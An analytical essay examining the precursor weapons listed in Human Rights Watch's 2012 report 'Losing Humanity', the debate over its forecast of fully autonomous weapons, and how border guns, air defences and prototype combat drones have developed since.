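# The precursor weapons in "Losing Humanity" (2012) and the predicted trend toward fully autonomous weapons

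## What the 2012 report listed and what it concluded

*Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots* is a 50-page report about weapons that would choose and attack their targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch, an international organisation that investigates abuses by governments and armed groups, wrote it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School and published it on 19 November 2012. The report had a political purpose, and in an accompanying statement Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban such weapons before they existed.

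Most of the report concerns law and ethics. Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from combatants well enough to satisfy the laws of war, and that nobody would be held responsible for the unlawful deaths they caused. Because few governments would spend effort on banning something that no one was likely to build, Human Rights Watch also set out to show that the weapons were being developed. It acknowledged that they did not yet exist, but inferred a trend toward full autonomy from military plans and from existing weapons and prototypes, which it called precursors.

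### What counts as fully autonomous

Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a *human on the loop*, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a *human out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction. A contemporary writer on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, credited these categories with separating the issue of autonomous weapons from the debate over remotely piloted drones, which people had often confused with it.

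*Losing Humanity* uses the term *fully autonomous weapon* for any weapon with the human out of the loop, and for any weapon whose supervisor has so little power that it is effectively unsupervised. According to the recommendations, a person may not have enough time to override a computer's decision to fire, or a single operator may be unable to adequately monitor a swarm of dozens of aircraft. Human Rights Watch left the exact line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy to further study.

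The report takes another distinction from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield. An *automatic* machine performs a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, such as a robot arm painting a car, which is Sharkey's example. An *autonomous* machine also follows a program, but it works in an open, unstructured environment and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect. A machine can be autonomous in this sense without thinking or having purposes of its own.

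The distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons determines how to classify the C-RAM, an American gun in the report that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. The report quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who wrote that the gun's operator has only a veto, must use it within half a second, and will seldom challenge the machine's judgement. The report calls such deference *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. If nominal supervision were enough to make a weapon fully autonomous, the C-RAM would already qualify, and the statement that no such weapons existed would be false. The C-RAM counts as automatic instead because it responds to a narrow kind of event with a fixed sequence of actions.

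The US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons differently. Under its first directive on the subject, issued two days after the report, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The definition expressly includes weapons that a person supervises. The law professors Anderson and Waxman noted in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some weapons already in defensive use were autonomous by that definition, including the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Whether the report's forecast was about future weapons therefore depended partly on which definition the reader used.

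### The eleven systems

The report discusses eleven precursor weapons. Four are automatic weapon defence systems, which detect incoming munitions and respond with a pre-programmed sequence. The other seven include the Harpy, a loitering munition (an expendable armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target when it finds one).

| System | Country | Type | Status in 2012 | Human role according to the report |
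|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | United States | Ship's gun against missiles and aircraft | In service since 1980 | At most, accepts or overrides the response within seconds |
| C-RAM | United States | Land-based gun against rockets, shells and mortar rounds | In service | Veto only, with about half a second to use it |
| Iron Dome | Israel | Interceptor missiles against rockets and shells | In service | Must decide almost at once whether to fire |
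| NBS Mantis | Germany | Guns that protect a base against incoming projectiles | Developed for bases in Afghanistan | Monitors; power to override unclear |
| SGR-1 | South Korea | Armed sentry robot | In place on the border with North Korea | Decides to fire, though an automatic mode exists |
| Sentry Tech | Israel | Remotely operated gun turrets | In place on the Gaza border | Decides to fire |
| Guardium | Israel | Unmanned patrol vehicle that can carry weapons | In service on the Gaza border | Some oversight, with autonomous missions possible |
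| X-47B | United States | Prototype combat aircraft for carriers | Unarmed, in flight tests | In the loop, but monitors the flight instead of steering |
| Taranis | United Kingdom | Prototype stealth combat aircraft | Unarmed demonstrator | Expected to stay in the loop |
| Harpy | Israel | Loitering munition against radars | In service | No human step described after launch |
| SWARMS | United States | Technology for flying many drones as one group | In tests | One person on the loop for the whole swarm |

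Human Rights Watch treated the defensive systems somewhat separately. It called them "one step on the road to autonomy" and did not focus on them. They seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and destroy munitions. It worried about the quality of supervision and about shrapnel from interceptions over populated areas. It listed Mantis to illustrate how little a supervisor may have left to do, and did not suggest that the system would soon seek out and attack people.

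*Losing Humanity* concluded overall that people still controlled the decision to use lethal force with the remaining weapons, but that these weapons were moving rapidly toward full autonomy. The Harpy does not fit the claim about human control well, and people later disputed whether it was already fully autonomous.

### The argument from trend

The report does not set its argument out formally. Put in order, it has five premises:

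1. Existing weapons and prototypes already carry out by themselves more of the work that people used to do.
2. Armed forces plan for more. The US Department of Defense's roadmap for unmanned systems for 2011–2036 foresees a gradual reduction in human control and decision-making. Its roadmap for ground vehicles names supervised autonomy as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. An Air Force plan for 2009–2047 expects people to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", and a Navy paper on undersea vehicles imagines craft that find, identify and destroy an enemy on their own, while admitting that the picture is futuristic.
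3. States have reasons to continue, because autonomy saves manpower, keeps soldiers out of danger and allows faster reactions than a human being can manage.
4. Official promises of human control leave room for change. The American one held for the foreseeable future, and Human Rights Watch noted that policy could shift as the capacity for autonomy grew.
5. In some weapons supervision is already thin, so the remaining distance is short.

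*Losing Humanity* concludes that "if this trend continues", people could begin to fade out of the decision to fire, keeping a limited oversight role or none. The case for a pre-emptive ban also depends on two other claims, that the resulting weapons would break the laws of war and that states would find them hard to give up once they had them. Tom Malinowski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, made the second claim in December 2012, in a reply that Wittes (2012) published in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems*. He argued that once major powers have built the weapons into their arsenals and strategies, and industries have grown up to produce them, reversing course will be difficult if not impossible.

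### How much the list can support

The table lists weapons at one date, so it cannot show a trend in the human role. That would require comparing the same kind of weapon at several dates and finding that the operator did less at each. Sorting the table by age does not help. The Phalanx, at sea since 1980, leaves its crew about as little to do as any weapon listed. The border guns and prototype aircraft are decades newer, and all of them kept a human in the loop, though in some cases only for the time being. The dates do suggest that autonomy spread to new settings, from ships to bases to borders and strike aircraft, but that is a different trend from the disappearance of human decision-making.

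The X-47B could fly a mission without a pilot at the controls, the Guardium could patrol a route, and the SWARMS aircraft could keep formation, but none of these tasks is target selection, the decision about which particular object or person to attack. Progress in flying is weak evidence of progress in choosing targets, which is far harder by Human Rights Watch's own account of the laws of war.

Human Rights Watch chose its examples because they were autonomous in some respect. It did not compare them with projects in which an armed force had kept, restored or insisted on human control, or with projects that a defence ministry had dropped. The list can therefore establish that precursors exist, but not how common they are or how often they lead to anything. Counting prototypes alongside weapons in service makes this problem worse, because a government that pays for a demonstrator has agreed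 to an experiment and may never buy the weapon. Neither the X-47B nor Taranis entered service.

The planning documents are better evidence of direction because they state what armed forces wanted. However, they are all American, they look up to four decades ahead, and they were not the only official statements. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, quoted the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which had concluded in July 2012 that the true value of autonomous systems lay in extending human capability, not in directly replacing people. He also cited Pentagon talking points saying that the United States had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons, apart from human-supervised ones for the local defence of manned vehicles and installations. Human Rights Watch's fourth premise, that plans change, answers this objection, and Schmitt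 agreed with it. But the possibility that plans will change is not evidence that anyone intends to change them, so it removes an obstacle to the forecast without making the forecast much more likely.

These objections weaken the list as proof that fully autonomous weapons were likely. A case for precaution needs less proof. If the harm would be grave and hard to reverse, a real possibility may be enough to justify acting early, and a handful of working examples and a few candid planning papers do much to establish that possibility. Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), a reply to critics written with the Harvard clinic, makes this argument. It borrows the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible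 damage. It also cites as a precedent the ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed in 1995 before the weapons were in use. Schmitt had already discounted that precedent because it was the only contemporary example of such a ban and states gave up very little by agreeing to it, since lasers that blind temporarily can generally do the same military job.

The reply is only partly convincing. Human Rights Watch was referring to uncertainty about whether better technology could make the weapons lawful. It treated their arrival as more or less settled, again citing the precursors and the military plans. The argument for acting now also depends more on the forecast than the argument for acting at all, because it assumes that the opportunity will close. How soon it closes depends on how fast the trend is moving, which the list of eleven does not show.

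### What the first critics disputed

The report drew a quick response, much of it from lawyers and much of it on Lawfare, a blog about national security law. Most of these critics opposed the proposed ban but did not dispute the predicted trend, and some had already forecast it. Seven months before the report appeared, Anderson and Waxman (2012) wrote in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* that lethal autonomous machines "will inevitably enter the future battlefield", one small step at a time.

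Anderson and Waxman also described how weapons might become autonomous step by step. In their scenario, a small armed robot scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city, detects the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts a person, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot attacks unless the person vetoes it. It then becomes clear that an enemy can jam or hack the link between robot and person. One response is to cut the link, which leaves the robot to its own programming. This is more useful than a list of precursors because it gives a reason for each step. But it is hypothetical, and Anderson and Waxman said they knew of no plans at the time to remove humans from drone firing decisions.

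After reading the report, Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*, again accepted that weapons development was heading toward greater automation. But they expected the human role to erode slowly and indistinctly, with no ascertainable point at which a human-controlled system becomes machine-controlled, and they concluded that a treaty would have nowhere to draw a line. If no such point exists, nobody can say when the report's prediction of fully autonomous weapons came true, or be sure that it has failed. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*, published by Anderson and Waxman (2012), Malinowski conceded that the advance would probably be incremental but denied that this made the line invisible. He wrote that the US military and others understand the difference between a human being and a machine making life-or-death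 decisions.

By the time of their essay for the Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman had become more guarded. They still considered automation in weapons inevitable, but now thought genuine autonomy would "probably remain rare for the foreseeable future" and would come from special pressures such as reaction speed. This amended the trend argument by allowing automation to spread almost everywhere while full autonomy stayed in a few niches. A list of increasingly automated weapons is as consistent with that outcome as with the one Human Rights Watch feared. Anderson and Waxman still rejected the view that law and ethics could wait until a system was available.

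Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, was harsher about timing. He wrote that a ban was premature because no such weapon had even "left the drawing board", though he too expected the systems to reach the battlefield at some point. He disputed the image of a machine that simply hunts and kills, maintaining that no country was contemplating a weapon without limits on where it could operate or what it could attack. That may well have been right, but it does not quite address the report's definition, because a weapon confined to one valley and one class of target still selects which object or person to attack within those limits.

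Wittes, Lawfare's editor, objected to a different prediction, about what machines would never be able to do. In *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, Wittes (2012) called autonomy a spectrum and said he was agnostic about whether and when automated fire would protect civilians better than human judgement. He mentioned a commercial robot that sorts pills by colour faster and more accurately than any person, and asked whether a machine might one day separate uniformed soldiers from civilians in the same way. Malinowski replied that the two tasks were vastly different, and that states would be able to field autonomous weapons long before machines could do the second. The report predicts both that machines will take over the decision to fire and that they will make it badly, so a reader could fairly ask why an army would buy them. Malinowski's answer was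 that once rivals deployed the weapons, the United States would come under pressure to follow, whether or not the technology had met its legal and ethical concerns.

The same exchange showed that the defensive systems fit awkwardly on the list. Malinowski said that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning automated systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. Wittes welcomed this but found it hard to reconcile with the report, which had described Iron Dome as a kind of precursor and whose recommendation covered weapons that leave a person too little time to intervene. John Dehn of the US Military Academy raised the same problem more gently in *John Dehn on Autonomous Robots and Targeting*, asking Human Rights Watch to clarify what "fully autonomous weapon" included or which targets it meant to put off limits. If the concern is attacks on people, four of the eleven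 systems are evidence about machine speed and human deference, but provide little evidence about the weapon in the forecast.

Malinowski returned to the subject in January 2013, in a post that Wittes (2013) introduced in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*. He now proposed a simple rule, no lethal force without a "man in the loop", which is stricter than the report's own definition because it would also exclude weapons under real supervision. He also said that everyone in the debate was trying to predict how people would deal with machines in the "very distant future", which is much further off than the report's talk of rapid movement suggests.

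Fewer writers rejected the forecast outright. Anderson and Waxman cited one dissenter from before the report, Werner Dahm, who had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that armed forces were unlikely to remove people from targeting in the foreseeable future. Two days after the report was published, *Rage Against the Machines* (2012), a blog post from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that fully autonomous weapons were "highly unlikely to ever exist" because every weapon belongs to a command structure and no officer would want to replace subordinates with something less responsive to orders. The point about officers is valid and counts against the incentives in the third premise. But the post also states that autonomous weapons "are already present", which is consistent with its forecast only if "fully autonomous" means free of all human orders. Human Rights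 Watch used the term more narrowly, for a machine that picks the target and fires on a mission that people gave it.

Human Rights Watch later began citing its opponents' forecasts in support of its own. In *Out of the loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) held that autonomous weapons would profoundly influence future warfare, and Human Rights Watch quoted their article on the prospect that such weapons might become the norm on the battlefield within a generation. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because advocates and critics had largely been reading the same American planning papers. In the quoted passage, Schmitt and Thurnher were describing the conclusions of US Department of Defense studies, and Anderson and Waxman had relied on the Air Force plan and the South Korean sentry robot, both of which are also in *Losing Humanity*.

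## Guns that stayed in place: Sentry Tech and Mantis

The border guns and base defences on the 2012 list now have a long enough record to show whether their operators' role has shrunk.

Sentry Tech is a line of unmanned gun towers along the fence between Israel and Gaza, developed by Rafael, an Israeli state-owned arms company. Israeli soldiers call it *Roeh-Yoreh*, "See-Shoot". The army began using it around 2008, partly to spare infantry from patrols that militants could ambush.

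### From the sensor to the shot

Human Rights Watch described a 60-kilometre border with a "kill zone" 1 to 1.5 kilometres deep, and both figures match earlier press reports. In *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border*, Opall-Rome (2007) wrote that the army was adding weapons to sensors already in place along those 60 kilometres. Defense Industry Daily reported in *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* that a .50-calibre machine gun can typically control an area 1 to 1.5 kilometres deep.

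Human Rights Watch gave the guns' calibre as "12.7mm or a .50 caliber", which are the same size, since half an inch is 12.7 millimetres. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives 7.62 millimetres, a smaller round. Both sizes were probably in use, since StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) describes 12.7 mm guns with a range of 2,000 metres and, on some towers, 7.62 mm guns with a range of 800 metres. A gun that reaches 2 kilometres in each direction covers 4 kilometres of fence, so 15 would span the border, and StrategyPage's estimate of 16 or 17 allows for some overlap. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, a documentary made with *The Washington Post* after the attack of October 2023, describes a much denser line, with a tower every few hundred yards.

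Cameras, radar and other sensors feed an operations room some distance from the fence. When a reporter visited the one at Nahal Oz for Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), the gun and camera at the border post were a couple of miles from the room. Each soldier watched three screens, each showing five views. If someone came too close to the fence, the soldier marked the spot with a red diamond, which set off a siren and sent the position up the chain of command or out to troops.

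*Haaretz* had described the rest of the procedure six years earlier, in an article that a blog reprinted under the title *June 3, 2010* (2010). The lookout judges from a person's gait and what they are carrying whether they might be a militant, a step the army calls "incriminating". Her shift commander checks the screen and passes the case to the battalion's war room, where the battalion commander or his deputy decides whether to open fire. A specially qualified lookout sits down at the gun's controls only after that decision. She opens the metal dome on the tower, aims with a joystick and presses the button. An officer in the adjacent room operates one of the gun's two safety catches. The procedure takes less than two minutes. The commander may also order a shot near the person, or just have the dome opened as a warning.

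This arrangement has several humans in the loop by any definition, and they choose the targets, but their presence does not make the shooting lawful. The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control* reported in 2010 that the guns had killed several dozen Palestinians, according to Israeli media. It also reported that critics accused the army of firing on civilians who entered a closed strip up to 300 metres deep inside Gaza.

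Human Rights Watch's main evidence that the guns might later fire without a human was a remark by an Israeli commander, who said that the army would have to keep a man in the loop "at least in the initial phases" of deployment. Defense Industry Daily similarly wrote that the guns needed a human to fire them "for now". These phrases deserve some weight because the technical obstacle to full autonomy was unusually low. A senior Israeli official said at the time that nobody had any business approaching the fence. If anyone in a forbidden strip counts as a target, a motion sensor and a map are enough to select targets, and the machine doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

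By the spring of 2023, about fifteen years into the "initial phases", the army still left the decision to people, who needed more than someone's presence to act. Rotem Horowitz, who watched the camera feeds for two years until that spring, told PBS that operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before acting, and that they usually fired near people to scare them off.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

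On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters attacked the equipment guarding the fence, then breached the fence in about 30 places. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that they used drones available online for as little as $6,500 to knock out cameras, communications and remote-controlled guns. Ynetnews' *Step-by-step* used footage of the attack to identify See-Shoot as one of the targets, and gave Hamas's figure of 35 drones in the opening strike. Snipers shot at cameras and, according to *The October 7 Hamas attack* (Carchidi, 2023), at the guns' exposed ammunition boxes.

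It is less clear how many guns they disabled. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* (2023) reported Israeli officials' first assessments that drones and sniper fire had instantly left the border defenceless. CTech's *Barrier Breakdown or Breakthrough?* (2025) also says that simple drones disabled Rafael's guns, and it mentions no exceptions.

Some of the guns did work that day. PBS shows video of a tower near Kissufim firing on fighters as they approached the fence. Its reporters verified drone or ground attacks on at least two towers, including one that drones hit twice, but could not judge the damage from the footage. A later military investigation, described in Ynetnews' *IDF probe reveals heroic last stand against elite Hamas terrorists*, found that a lookout with a remote-controlled heavy machine gun killed attackers who were escaping in a stolen Humvee.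 The guns in these two accounts were remotely operated, as before.

The attackers also reached the operators, overrunning the Nahal Oz base and setting fire to the command post where the lookouts were sheltering, according to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. Sixteen lookouts were among the 53 soldiers who died at the base. Dany Tirza, a former head of the military's fence administration, told PBS that command of the whole area ran through one control system, which Hamas had cut.

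This is close to Anderson and Waxman's scenario of an enemy attacking the link between a robot and its operator. A gun that fired by itself would not have needed the operations room, but it would still have been a stationary target for a drone carrying explosives. The attack is therefore a much better argument for protecting the towers than for automating them. Carchidi blamed human strategy for the failure, especially the belief that technology allowed the army to keep few soldiers at the border.

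That day, helicopter pilots near Nahal Oz spotted a Humvee the attackers had stolen but held their fire because they suspected captives were inside. A gun set to fire automatically on any vehicle heading for Gaza would have hit it.

### More automation, but around the trigger

Israel has since bought weapons that automate the steps before and after the decision to fire. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported a contract worth 6.7 million shekels for the SMASH Hopper, a remote-controlled weapon station that weighs about 15 kilograms, with delivery in the second half of 2026. The defence ministry wants it mainly for use against drones on the northern border. The station scans for and detects targets automatically, while an operator controls it from a safe distance.

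Its maker, Smart Shooter, had already supplied turrets that the army tried out in the West Bank in 2022, firing tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. In the Los Angeles Times article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, the company's chief executive said that a person always selects the target and the munition. The turret then fires only after software has assessed wind speed, distance and velocity. The software therefore takes over part of the aiming and controls the exact moment of firing, but the operator still decides whom to shoot.

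Detection has changed more. The Jerusalem Post describes a new surveillance system, already in service along Israel's borders, that automatically finds and tracks movement. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* describes a network called Area Grip that detects events in live video and sends them directly to soldiers in the field. In 2016 a lookout at Nahal Oz had to notice the intruder herself among fifteen views. Lookouts now increasingly see what software has flagged, so the software has some influence over who becomes a target, although it does not fire.

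Israel Aerospace Industries has demonstrated to the army the system that comes nearest to the forecast. CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* reports that it combines sensors, robots and armed drones under a small team of operators, and that the company calls it autonomous. The company has not said who approves a strike, and the demonstration does not show that the army has deployed the system.

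According to public accounts, Israel has automated more of the detection, tracking and aiming on its borders, but people still give the command to fire. An army has little reason to advertise an automatic firing mode, so its absence from press reports is weak evidence that none exists. Guardium, the unmanned patrol vehicle on the 2012 list, did not become an autonomous weapon either. The army began replacing it with unmanned pickup trucks in the mid-2010s.

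### South Korea's sentry robot

The SGR-1, also called the SGR-A1, guards the border with North Korea. Its heat and motion sensors alert a command centre, where soldiers can speak to the person detected and decide whether to fire. Human Rights Watch stated that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also cited the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which had reported an automatic mode in which the robot could make the decision. But Huh Kwang-hak, a spokesman for the manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but could not automatically fire on what they detected. The conflicting accounts may refer to different versions of the robot, or the automatic mode may have existed but never been switched on.

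Little is public about the robot's later use, since South Korea classified the project and has not said how many it installed. A 2022 Los Angeles Times article counts the guns on that border among remote-controlled weapons, which fits the company's denial, but it mentions them only in passing. Better evidence comes from a rival South Korean turret, the Super aEgis II, whose maker, DoDAAM, was already selling the technology for full autonomy. DoDAAM told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but all its customers had asked for safeguards, so an operator now had to enter a password before the gun could shoot.

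### Mantis and the time left for a decision

The German arms company Rheinmetall built Mantis to protect military camps from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radar detects an incoming projectile, a computer calculates its path, and the guns fire shells that release metal pellets in the projectile's way. According to *Losing Humanity*, the system detects targets about 3 kilometres away and responds within 4.5 seconds with six 35 mm guns, which can fire 1,000 rounds a minute. If that is the rate of each gun, the six together can fire about 100 rounds a second.

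A rocket detected 3 kilometres from the camp and flying straight at it at a constant 300 metres per second would arrive in 10 seconds. This speed is only an illustration, since real rockets vary widely and slow down in flight. If Mantis takes its full 4.5 seconds to respond, the rocket is then 1,650 metres away. If the guns must destroy it at least 500 metres from the camp, 3.8 seconds remain before it reaches that distance. The shells need about half a second of that to get there.

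| Assumed rocket speed | Time from detection to impact | Distance left after 4.5 seconds | Spare time before the rocket is 500 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 15 s | 2,100 m | 8.0 s |
| 300 m/s | 10 s | 1,650 m | 3.8 s |
| 400 m/s | 7.5 s | 1,200 m | 1.8 s |
| 600 m/s | 5 s | 300 m | None |

The last column shows the longest a person could take to decide without spoiling the defence. At 300 metres per second, that is enough time to notice an alarm and press a button, but hardly enough to find out whether the computer has made a mistake. At 600 metres per second, there is no time to decide. Sentry Tech's approval chain, which takes just under two minutes, would be too slow here.

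An operator can still control the system beforehand by choosing when to switch it on and which parts of the sky it may fire into, and by checking whether friendly aircraft are nearby. These decisions are important, but they apply to a period and an area rather than to a particular projectile.

The German armed forces ordered Mantis for their bases in Afghanistan but never sent it there. The air force took it over and later used some of its sensors, without the guns, to warn a German camp in Mali of incoming fire. In 2023 Germany agreed to give Mantis to Slovakia, which wanted it to defend its eastern border, and Slovak forces have operated it since the transfer. Germany has ordered a mobile successor, the Skyranger 30, which is also an air defence gun and is meant chiefly for use against drones.

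### A step on the road, or a separate class

The Phalanx, at sea since 1980, is a better test of the predicted trend because it is much older. In its automatic mode, it searches for incoming missiles, evaluates them, fires and checks the result by itself. In January 2024, the destroyer USS *Gravely* used one in the Red Sea to shoot down a missile, fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen, that had come within about a mile of the ship. After more than four decades, the Phalanx was still doing the job it was designed for.

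The navy later extended the Phalanx to small boats and helicopters, and the designers of that version added a thermal camera so that sailors could identify the target by eye. The human role grew when the likely targets came to include craft with people aboard, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the Phalanx were an early stage of a weapon that hunts people.

This kind of automation might not spread beyond its current use, for good reasons. Little else looks like a missile approaching a ship at high speed, so a few measurements of speed and path can identify it. The target is usually unmanned, and waiting for a human decision may mean losing the ship. None of this is true of a man with a motorcycle in an olive grove near the Gaza fence. Progress in intercepting missiles helps little in deciding whether to shoot a person, so Human Rights Watch was right to treat the defensive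 systems separately.

But the class has changed somewhat. The C-RAM is essentially a Phalanx moved onto land, where more civilians are under the falling shrapnel and more friendly aircraft are overhead. The volume of incoming fire has also grown. Carchidi put the opening barrage of 7 October at about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes, or 2.5 a second, against Iron Dome's ten batteries. No team of operators could examine each of those rockets before approving an interception. Attacks on this scale, along with cheap drones, push armies to supervise the defence as a whole and leave individual shots to the computer.

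### How much the supervisor can do

All these weapons have someone at the controls, but the usual vocabulary makes them sound more alike than they are. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes "human in the loop" as a simplified way of relating people to increasingly automated processes. The battalion commander at Gaza can look at the screen and refuse, while the C-RAM operator has only half a second to veto.

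The Patriot, an American air defence missile, has shown that automation bias can lead to deaths. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American fighter. A Defense Science Board review found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. People were in a position to stop both launches, but they lacked the necessary information and were not in the habit of doubting the system.

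Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international security, generalised from such cases in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air defence systems. They argued that operators can exercise real control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question the system's recommendations. They believed that decades of automation had eroded all of these conditions, and that armed forces had come to accept the operator's reduced role as normal without any public decision to do so.

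This gives the "step on the road" argument a more plausible form. Even if the Phalanx never develops into a weapon that attacks people, it may have accustomed armed forces to accepting a person with a veto and no time to use it as human control, and they may apply that standard to other weapons. There is fairly strong evidence that the Phalanx has accustomed them to this standard. The border guns are a counterexample to the claim that they apply it to other weapons, since Israel had operated Iron Dome for more than a decade by October 2023 and still required an officer's approval before a lookout could fire.

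More human involvement does not always mean fewer mistakes, either. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them.

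## Prototype combat aircraft: the X-47B and Taranis

An aircraft can take off, navigate, refuel and land by itself while a human still chooses every target. The X-47B and Taranis stood out mainly for how they flew, but the forecast in "Losing Humanity" was about who chooses the targets. Human Rights Watch (2012) made the same distinction the day after publication, when it left armed drones out of its proposed ban because a person remotely selects their targets.

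Flying and targeting also pose very different engineering problems. The X-47B used precision relative GPS for its carrier landings, according to *UCAS demo timeline*, a history by the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR). In such a system, the ship and the aircraft each calculate their position from satellites, the ship transmits its own, and the aircraft steers by the difference, which cancels most of the errors that affect both receivers. Landing on a moving deck is hard, but the ship supplies its position, and anyone watching can see whether the hook caught the wire. A targeting system has to identify enemies who hide and may look like civilians, and it gets no such confirmation afterwards that it was right.

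### The X-47B's test record

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs for the US Navy. *Losing Humanity* reported that the aircraft would fly a pre-programmed mission and return to base in response to mouse clicks from an operator, who would monitor the flight but not steer. The prototype carried no weapons, but it had two weapons bays and a payload capacity of 4,500 pounds, so a later model might carry out strikes.

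The X-47B first flew in February 2011. On 29 November 2012, ten days after the report came out, a land-based catapult launched one for the first time, and on 14 May 2013 one took off from the carrier USS *George H.W. Bush*. On 10 July 2013 an X-47B landed twice on the same ship, becoming the first unmanned aircraft to land on a carrier.

The third attempt that day failed. According to NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, the aircraft detected an error in one of its three navigation computers and diverted to an airfield in Virginia. Five days later the second X-47B also abandoned its approach and landed ashore, so only two of the four attempts succeeded (Ewing, 2013, *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts*). The programme manager still maintained that the system had performed as expected throughout. This is defensible for the July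 diversion, since the aircraft detected its own fault and landed safely elsewhere, as its designers intended. But two landings were a small sample. NAVAIR reported after the July trials that budget cuts and the fleet's other commitments had ruled out additional carrier tests, though the X-47B flew from another carrier, USS *Theodore Roosevelt*, that November.

In August 2014 the X-47B returned to the *Theodore Roosevelt* and, according to Aviation Week, practised moving around the deck and flying in the landing pattern with crewed aircraft. The last test was refuelling by the Navy's method, in which the tanker trails a hose ending in a basket and the receiving aircraft flies a rigid probe into it. On 15 April 2015 the X-47B linked up with a tanker but took no fuel, and turbulence forced the team to abort at least one other attempt, according to a news report reposted by the blogger spendergast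 (2015). A week later it took on more than 4,000 pounds of fuel. The U.S. Navy's *X-47B First to Complete Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2015) announced that this completed the final test objective, and the Navy planned to retire the aircraft.

None of these tests involved a target. *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Highlights Command-Control of Unmanned Aircraft*, published in Electronic Design, notes that neither X-47B carried weapons and that the programme included no sensor tests. The demonstration cost more than $1.4 billion and produced a good deal of evidence about landing and refuelling, but none about whether such an aircraft could find a target or decide whether to attack it.

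### Why the Navy chose a tanker

The Navy kept changing its mind about what a carrier drone was for. UCLASS, the planned successor to the X-47B, was meant for surveillance and strike. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) traces how its requirements changed up to 2015, and the last row of the table adds the 2016 decision.

| Date | Project | Main tasks | Airspace |
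|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Naval combat drone | Reconnaissance ahead of crewed aircraft | Protected |
| 2003 | Joint project with the Air Force | Strike, attacks on air defences, jamming, reconnaissance | Deep inside enemy territory |
| 2006 | Navy project that included the X-47B | Strike, attacks on air defences, reconnaissance | High-threat |
| 2011 | UCLASS | Surveillance and precision strike | Highly contested |
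| 2012–13 | UCLASS, revised | Surveillance, with light strikes against terrorists | Mostly uncontested |
| 2016 | MQ-25 | Refuelling other aircraft | Away from enemy defences |

Ambitions for the Navy's planned aircraft rose until about 2011 and then fell. On 19 December 2012, a month after *Losing Humanity* appeared, a Pentagon council of senior officers made the decisive cut, rewriting the requirements to favour surveillance of lightly defended territory. The council made affordability its first priority, and Dyke Weatherington, the Pentagon's director of unmanned warfare, attributed the weaker strike capability to "fiscal realities". However, the Navy had only postponed the strike role. In January 2014 its civilian head, Ray Mabus, still described the goal as an autonomous aircraft capable of precision strike in contested airspace.

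In March 2015 Senator John McCain, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged the Pentagon to build a long-range strike drone after all. Some critics suspected naval aviators of protecting crewed strike aircraft from competition. That motive is plausible but hard to document, whereas the budget pressure is on the record.

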